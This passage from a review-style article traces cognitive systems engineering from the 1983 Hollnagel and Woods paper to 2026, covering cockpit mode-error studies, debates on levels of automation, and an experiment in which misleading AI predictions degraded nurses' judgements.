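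Other parts of the flight turned up similar gaps:

- Five pilots correctly expected both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off.
- Five knew the altitude at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available.
- Three could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and seven could name none. A pilot might have to leave this mode in a hurry to avoid another aircraft.
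- When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice. The relevant markings had simply vanished from a display they were looking at.

Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees and two of the fourteen experienced pilots entered a new target at least once and then forgot to switch on the mode that would act on it. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

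Sarter and Woods chose situations that they expected to be difficult, and several results come from answers to questions, so these figures are not rates of error in ordinary flying. Two of the sixteen pilots who forgot the autothrottle said they would have held the throttles back by hand "just in case", which could have worked, though the researchers doubted that they would have done it. The study had no comparison group in an older cockpit, so it cannot show that automation had made these pilots worse overall. It shows that qualified pilots could operate the system well on a normal day and still misunderstand it in ways that would matter in an emergency.

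The data poorly support one of Sarter and Woods's conclusions, that the trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation. Most trainees did use it when asked to join a radio course soon after take-off, but all six chose a simpler mode for a restricted climb. Five of the six also chose a simpler mode for an unplanned descent at high altitude, where most of the experienced pilots preferred the more automated method. Six trainees are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

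The study gives CSE fairly good support on the point that matters most for design, that the person and the machine should be studied together. A mode error requires a person who has lost track of the machine's mode and a machine in which the same action can have different effects, so examining either alone would miss it. Sarter and Woods suggested reducing the number of modes, training pilots to manage them in realistic situations, and designing displays that show what the automation is doing and will do next, but they did not test any of these changes in a cockpit. Norman's cognitive engineering could have led to much the same advice, since mode error was partly his concept, and the study was not designed to distinguish between the two approaches.

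### A craft or an engineering discipline?

In February 1998 the journal *Ergonomics* published a debate about whether cognitive engineering amounted to engineering. John Dowell and John Long argued that the design of cognitive work and tools was still mostly a craft, dependent on the experience and insight of individual designers. They wanted a discipline in which designers could state a design problem explicitly and prescribe a solution, and they proposed concepts for stating such problems.

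*Integrating domain and worksystem models* (1996) separates the "domain" from the "worksystem", as Dowell and Long had done in 1989, and applies the distinction to a reconstruction of air traffic management. The domain consists of the physical and informational objects that the work changes, and the worksystem consists of the operators and devices that change them. Aircraft, for instance, would belong to the domain, and controllers and their screens to the worksystem.

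The worksystem looks a lot like Hollnagel and Woods's joint system, but the separation is harder to reconcile with Woods's triad, in which the world cannot be studied apart from the people and tools. If designers can state the required result, such as keeping aircraft a certain distance apart, without mentioning the equipment, the separation lets them compare two kinds of equipment fairly. But new equipment may change the traffic itself by letting controllers accept more aircraft, and then the original statement of the problem no longer describes their work.

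Hockey and Westerman (1998), in *Advancing Human-Factors Involvement in Engineering Design*, welcomed the proposal but doubted that it improved on existing human factors methods. They particularly questioned its treatment of measurement. This is a serious difficulty for a discipline meant to prescribe solutions, because designers must be able to measure how well a worksystem performs to show that a prescription has worked.

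Flach was more optimistic about the field as it stood. His commentary, *Cognitive Systems Engineering: Putting Things in Context* (1998), argues that detailed stories about real work are a vital way to reach general conclusions and can come before more formal theories. The cockpit study is a reasonable example, since it began with pilots' accounts of particular incidents and led to a general description of what makes modes hard to follow. The study also supports part of Dowell and Long's complaint, because a designer who read it would learn that fewer modes are better but would still have to judge how many were too many.

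Hollnagel's three-page *Comments on Conception of the Cognitive Engineering Design Problem* (1998) describes engineering as the systematic application of science to designing, building and using things, and gives the three activities equal weight. This definition fits poorly with Dowell and Long's focus on design problems, because pilots and technicians keep changing how they use a system long after its designers have finished. Hollnagel then asks what the word "cognitive" adds. The answer depends on which of the two readings of CSE is meant, since "cognitive" could describe the knowledge an engineer applies or the kind of system the engineer is trying to build.

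The *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* reprinted the 1983 paper in its August 1999 issue. The abstract still contained the term "Man-Machine Systems", although the journal had dropped "Man-Machine" from its own title.

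## Influence on automation and AI research, 2000 to 2026

### From symbols to control

Hollnagel and Woods revised their definition of a cognitive system in a 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering*. Hollnagel was its principal author, and Woods led a companion volume of practical cases in 2006. Bade's review of both books, *Cognitive systems* (2008), quotes the new definition, in which a cognitive system changes its behaviour based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is disorder, so the phrase roughly means keeping things in order, as a crew does when it holds a reactor steady after a pump fails. Hollnagel defines a cognitive system more plainly as one that "is able to control what it does".

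The new definition of a cognitive system is broader than the 1983 version and omits its troublesome phrase, "symbol manipulation". Hollnagel includes people, higher animals, organisations and certain kinds of machines, so a power company that rewrites its procedures after an accident would count.

This loses some precision about machines. A thermostat follows fixed rules, so it seems to fail the definition Bade quotes, but it arguably meets a looser one that Sanderson quotes from later in the same book, "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior". The analyst also sets the limits of a joint system, based on the system's purpose and the focus of the study (Baxter, 2011). Baxter adds that CSE in practice concentrates on tools that are complicated to use, partly unpredictable or involved in a process that changes by itself. This excludes a carpenter's hammer, although the definition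 includes it.

The 2005 book defines "control" more precisely by describing four degrees of it. In the scrambled mode, people have too little time and act almost at random. In the opportunistic mode they follow habit or association, in the tactical mode they follow plans, and in the strategic mode they have time to predict what will happen and weigh several goals.

Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), used this scale to study pilots and cockpit automation as joint cognitive systems. Twelve airline crews flew a simulated Boeing 747 whose autopilot stopped following the heading they had set. Birds then disabled one engine and damaged two more. Industry experts rated the crews, and the researchers graded the control of nine crews from the higher and lower ends of those ratings. The crew with the second-highest grade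 carried out 71% of the engine-management actions the experts wanted, compared with 14% for a crew that fell into the scrambled mode.

Ten other crews flew a simulated Airbus A330 from Amsterdam and had to choose where to land after engine trouble and a lightning strike, with a storm approaching the airport. In the five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, planning made up about 76% of the activities of crews that landed in Brussels, compared with 52% for those that returned to Amsterdam. The Brussels crews also tended to score better with the experts, partly because the experts' checklist gave credit for not landing at Amsterdam.

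The 747 comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers chose crews from both ends of the ratings, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is, and they did not test the pattern statistically. The paper appeared in a special issue on Hollnagel's work. It does show that observers can grade control from recordings of a flight, so the 2005 definition can be applied in practice to some extent.

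The 2005 book also warns about tools that come between people and their work. Some tools amplify what an operator can do and keep the operator in contact with the process. Others interpret the process, so the operator knows only what the tool presents. Hollnagel and Woods thought more sophisticated computers would tempt people to rely on them as interpreters. A doctor who reads a program's summary of a patient's record but never opens the record is using the program as an interpreter.

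Hollnagel and Woods also doubted that interfaces could adapt to their users outside narrow settings, because machines lacked good models of people and were unlikely to acquire them in the foreseeable future. That forecast has proved less accurate, since language models respond to loosely worded requests on a very wide range of subjects.

### The dispute over dividing tasks

Dividing tasks by what people and machines each do better assumes that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, call this substitution and argue that it cannot succeed, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Dekker and Woods thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

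Hollnagel and Dekker cite an example from a 1996 study by Woods and Richard Cook. Hospitals had introduced new technology for monitoring patients during heart operations. Before every operation, technicians had to plug in the sensor cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero, assign the channels to a window and call up that window to get a usable display. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A list of tasks drawn up before the equipment arrived would not have included any of this work.

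The best-known alternative is the model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). It divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. A hospital might let a machine collect and analyse a patient's vital signs but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which was also Dekker and Woods's main premise two years later. The two sides disagreed about whether a designer can predict these changes from the stage and level of automation.

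Researchers then began to dispute the concepts they used to measure those changes. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation were "folk models" without a strong scientific basis. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments supported all three, and that researchers could measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also complained that their critics had caricatured the levels model and made factual errors about it.

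Their side's main evidence is a 2014 analysis of 18 studies, summarised in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

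Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), object that this evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 studies included anyone else, and one of those used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. The four studies supplied 12 correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness. Ten were zero, which here means that a study found no statistically significant difference, but a small study can easily miss a real difference.

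Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear operators, who used a computerised procedure system at different degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen their performance, and by the researchers' measure it improved their situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues answered that this was not a fair test, for several reasons:

- The fault was in a valve in the plant, and the procedure system itself kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation fails.
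- The awareness measure asked which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The study did not measure routine performance, and may have had too few crews to detect a difference.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

The first two objections are strong, and the second fits the difficulty at Three Mile Island rather well. But they show only that the experiment failed to refute the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

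Some industries have found simple levels of automation unhelpful in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on several airlines that trained pilots to use defined levels. The airlines abandoned the scheme because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Carmakers and regulators still use a version of the levels for self-driving cars.

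The objection to substitution is convincing against a list that treats the rest of the job as fixed. It is less convincing against the levels model, which allows the rest of the job to change, although the model's predictions for expert work are poorly supported. Dekker and Woods's question also doesn't give a designer a method for choosing between two systems. The two sides sometimes give similar advice. NASA hosts slides that defend the levels approach and propose making automation more transparent, so that people cope better when it fails. Sarter and Woods suggested much the same for cockpits in 1993.

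### Team players and stretched systems

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and three colleagues published "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity", in which they argued that a machine working closely with people should make its status and intentions clear, behave predictably, accept direction and help limit the effort of coordinating. Woods used the phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do a great deal without showing people what they are doing, as the flight management system did when it changed modes.

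A related rule in the 2006 book is that it is not cooperation if either partner does everything. By this standard, a program that produces a finished answer for someone to accept or reject is a poor teammate, however good the answer. It may still be the better tool if its answers are reliable and easy to check, so the rule does not show that every job needs cooperation.

Jamieson and Skraaning were sympathetic to the team metaphor but warned that relying on it alone could also narrow designers' thinking. In planning highly automated nuclear plants, they had met questions on which research on levels of automation offered no useful guidance. Should operators deal with many automated agents separately or through a single one? Should one crew member talk to an agent, or should the whole crew hear the exchange? The same questions arise for an office that uses several AI agents. *Shared Understanding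 in Human-AI Teams* (2026) cites the 2004 article.

The 2006 book also collects what Woods and Hollnagel called laws of joint cognitive systems. Sanderson describes five groups of laws, covering adaptation, models of the future, collaboration, responsibility, and the differences between people and computers. According to the law of stretched systems, one of the laws of adaptation, people soon use any improvement to work faster or harder. For example, if a better alarm display lets two operators do the work of three, the company may remove the third operator, and the crew will again have no time to spare when something unusual happens.

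These laws are generalisations from field studies, and they lack the quantities needed to calculate how far a system will stretch. Sanderson advises analysts to look for cases where a law is absent as well as cases where it holds, which is sensible because laws this broad are easy to confirm. One law contrasts "literal minded" artificial agents with people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. "Literal minded" describes language models less well than it described the programs of 2006.

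Stretched systems are a central concern of resilience engineering, the study of how systems adapt to surprises. Hollnagel and Woods edited the field's first major book with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in 2006, and Woltjer and colleagues describe Hollnagel's work as moving from CSE into the new field. Hollnagel later argued that safety researchers should study how work usually succeeds as well as why it sometimes fails. Woods credits "several other major lines of inquiry" besides CSE as sources of resilience engineering. Baxter traces it directly to safety engineering and attributes its link with CSE partly to people who worked in both fields.

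### Nurses and AI predictions

In 1985 Woods wrote that little was known about whether people could catch a machine's mistakes. Forty years later, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others.

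The participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The fall can exceed 100% because it is measured against how well people told the two groups of patients apart without AI. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 4. Losing 100% of that three-point gap would mean rating both groups the same, and losing 120% would mean being slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

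The notes did little to help people resist a bad prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". It is therefore unclear whether a less prominent display would have misled people less.

The result supports the 1983 paper's case for studying people and machines together. Misleading predictions led participants to misjudge cases they could otherwise have got right. Someone who tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might have expected each to make up for the other's weaknesses, because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily alone, and neither was better on every case.

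The figures do not show that the tool would do more harm than good in a hospital, because that depends on how often it misleads people. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or reduced it by 110%, the average effect would be positive as long as fewer than about 35% of the predictions were misleading. Morey, Rayo and Woods object to judging a tool by such averages because a few missed emergencies may matter more than many small improvements.

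Most participants were undergraduates, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. They used tools built for the study in a simulation of remote monitoring, and a nurse at the bedside could also examine the patient. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls the experiment one of the largest of its kind, but this claim comes from the researchers' own university. The three also developed the testing method they recommend based on the results, so replication by another group would be valuable.

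### Language models as partners

By 2026 some researchers were applying the idea of a joint system to newer kinds of AI. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a paper in Chinese, proposes a "human-AI joint cognitive system" in which the team is the unit of analysis. It treats people and AI as cognitive equals but reserves the final decision for people. That could recreate the double bind Woods described in 1985, in which people have responsibility without real authority. The framework also borrows from research on situation awareness, a concept Dekker and Hollnagel had dismissed as a folk model.

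Research on language models has taken up similar ideas from other sources. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) treats the person and the model together as the unit of analysis, because the two can drift off course or reinforce each other's biases in conversation. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and on Edwin Hutchins's work on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. Its similarity to the 1983 paper is therefore weak evidence that Hollnagel and Woods influenced it.

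Even a direct citation can be hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, cites *Joint Cognitive Systems* but names Leveson as a third author. Leveson worked on the resilience engineering book, so the reference seems to be a mix-up of the two books.

### The fortieth anniversary

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society marked the paper's fortieth anniversary with two panels at its 2023 meeting in Washington. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I*, Rayo, Cooke and colleagues (2023) describe the speakers as having been "there at (or near) the beginning". Woods, one of the speakers, said that the joint cognitive system "ran counter to prevailing work on AI", which tried to solve cognitive work by algorithms alone. He also recalled that he and Hollnagel had already begun to see the brittleness of AI, its tendency to fail abruptly in situations its designers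 had not foreseen.

Woods's 1985 criticism of expert systems largely supports the first claim. The contrast was less sharp in 1983, when the definition still used AI's language of symbol manipulation. Brittleness is also a less general objection to AI than it was in the early 1980s, because current systems can handle many tasks that nobody specifically programmed them to do.

Nancy Cooke, who studies teams of people, robots and AI at Arizona State University, emphasised the word "systems". In her view, cognition in a nuclear control room happens in displays, decision aids and automation as well as in people's heads. She holds that adding AI makes a team more complex, but that researchers should still study how its members interact. Her view is close to the strong reading of the 1983 claim that a man-machine system is cognitive as a whole, and she has based experiments on it that measure interactions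 within a team.

HFES's *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part II* (2023), written by the second panel's organisers, states that the speakers' work had been used in aviation, healthcare, power generation and defence. Like Woods's account, this comes from people within the field. Also within the field, Dominguez, Rayo and colleagues (2021), in *Panel Discussion Cognitive Engineering*, report a view that cognitive engineering is not as well known as it should be and that organisations apply it ad hoc. Bade, an outsider, credited Hollnagel and Woods with a large effect on ergonomics but found that library and information researchers rarely cited them.

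Citation counts are little help in judging the influence of the 1983 paper alone. Woods's biographical note for the 2023 panel lists about 42,000 citations, but that figure covers all of his research.

At the first panel, Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2004 "team player" article, praised CSE's experiments but criticised its clever acronyms that make ideas seem new, its fashionable jargon and its misuse of scientific terms. "Anti-entropic ends" might be an example, since "keeping control" means nearly the same thing. He also warned that technology advances much faster than researchers can do good studies and publish them. The 2026 aviation paper is an example, since its two experiments used conventional automation and had already been covered in publications from 2016 and 2018.
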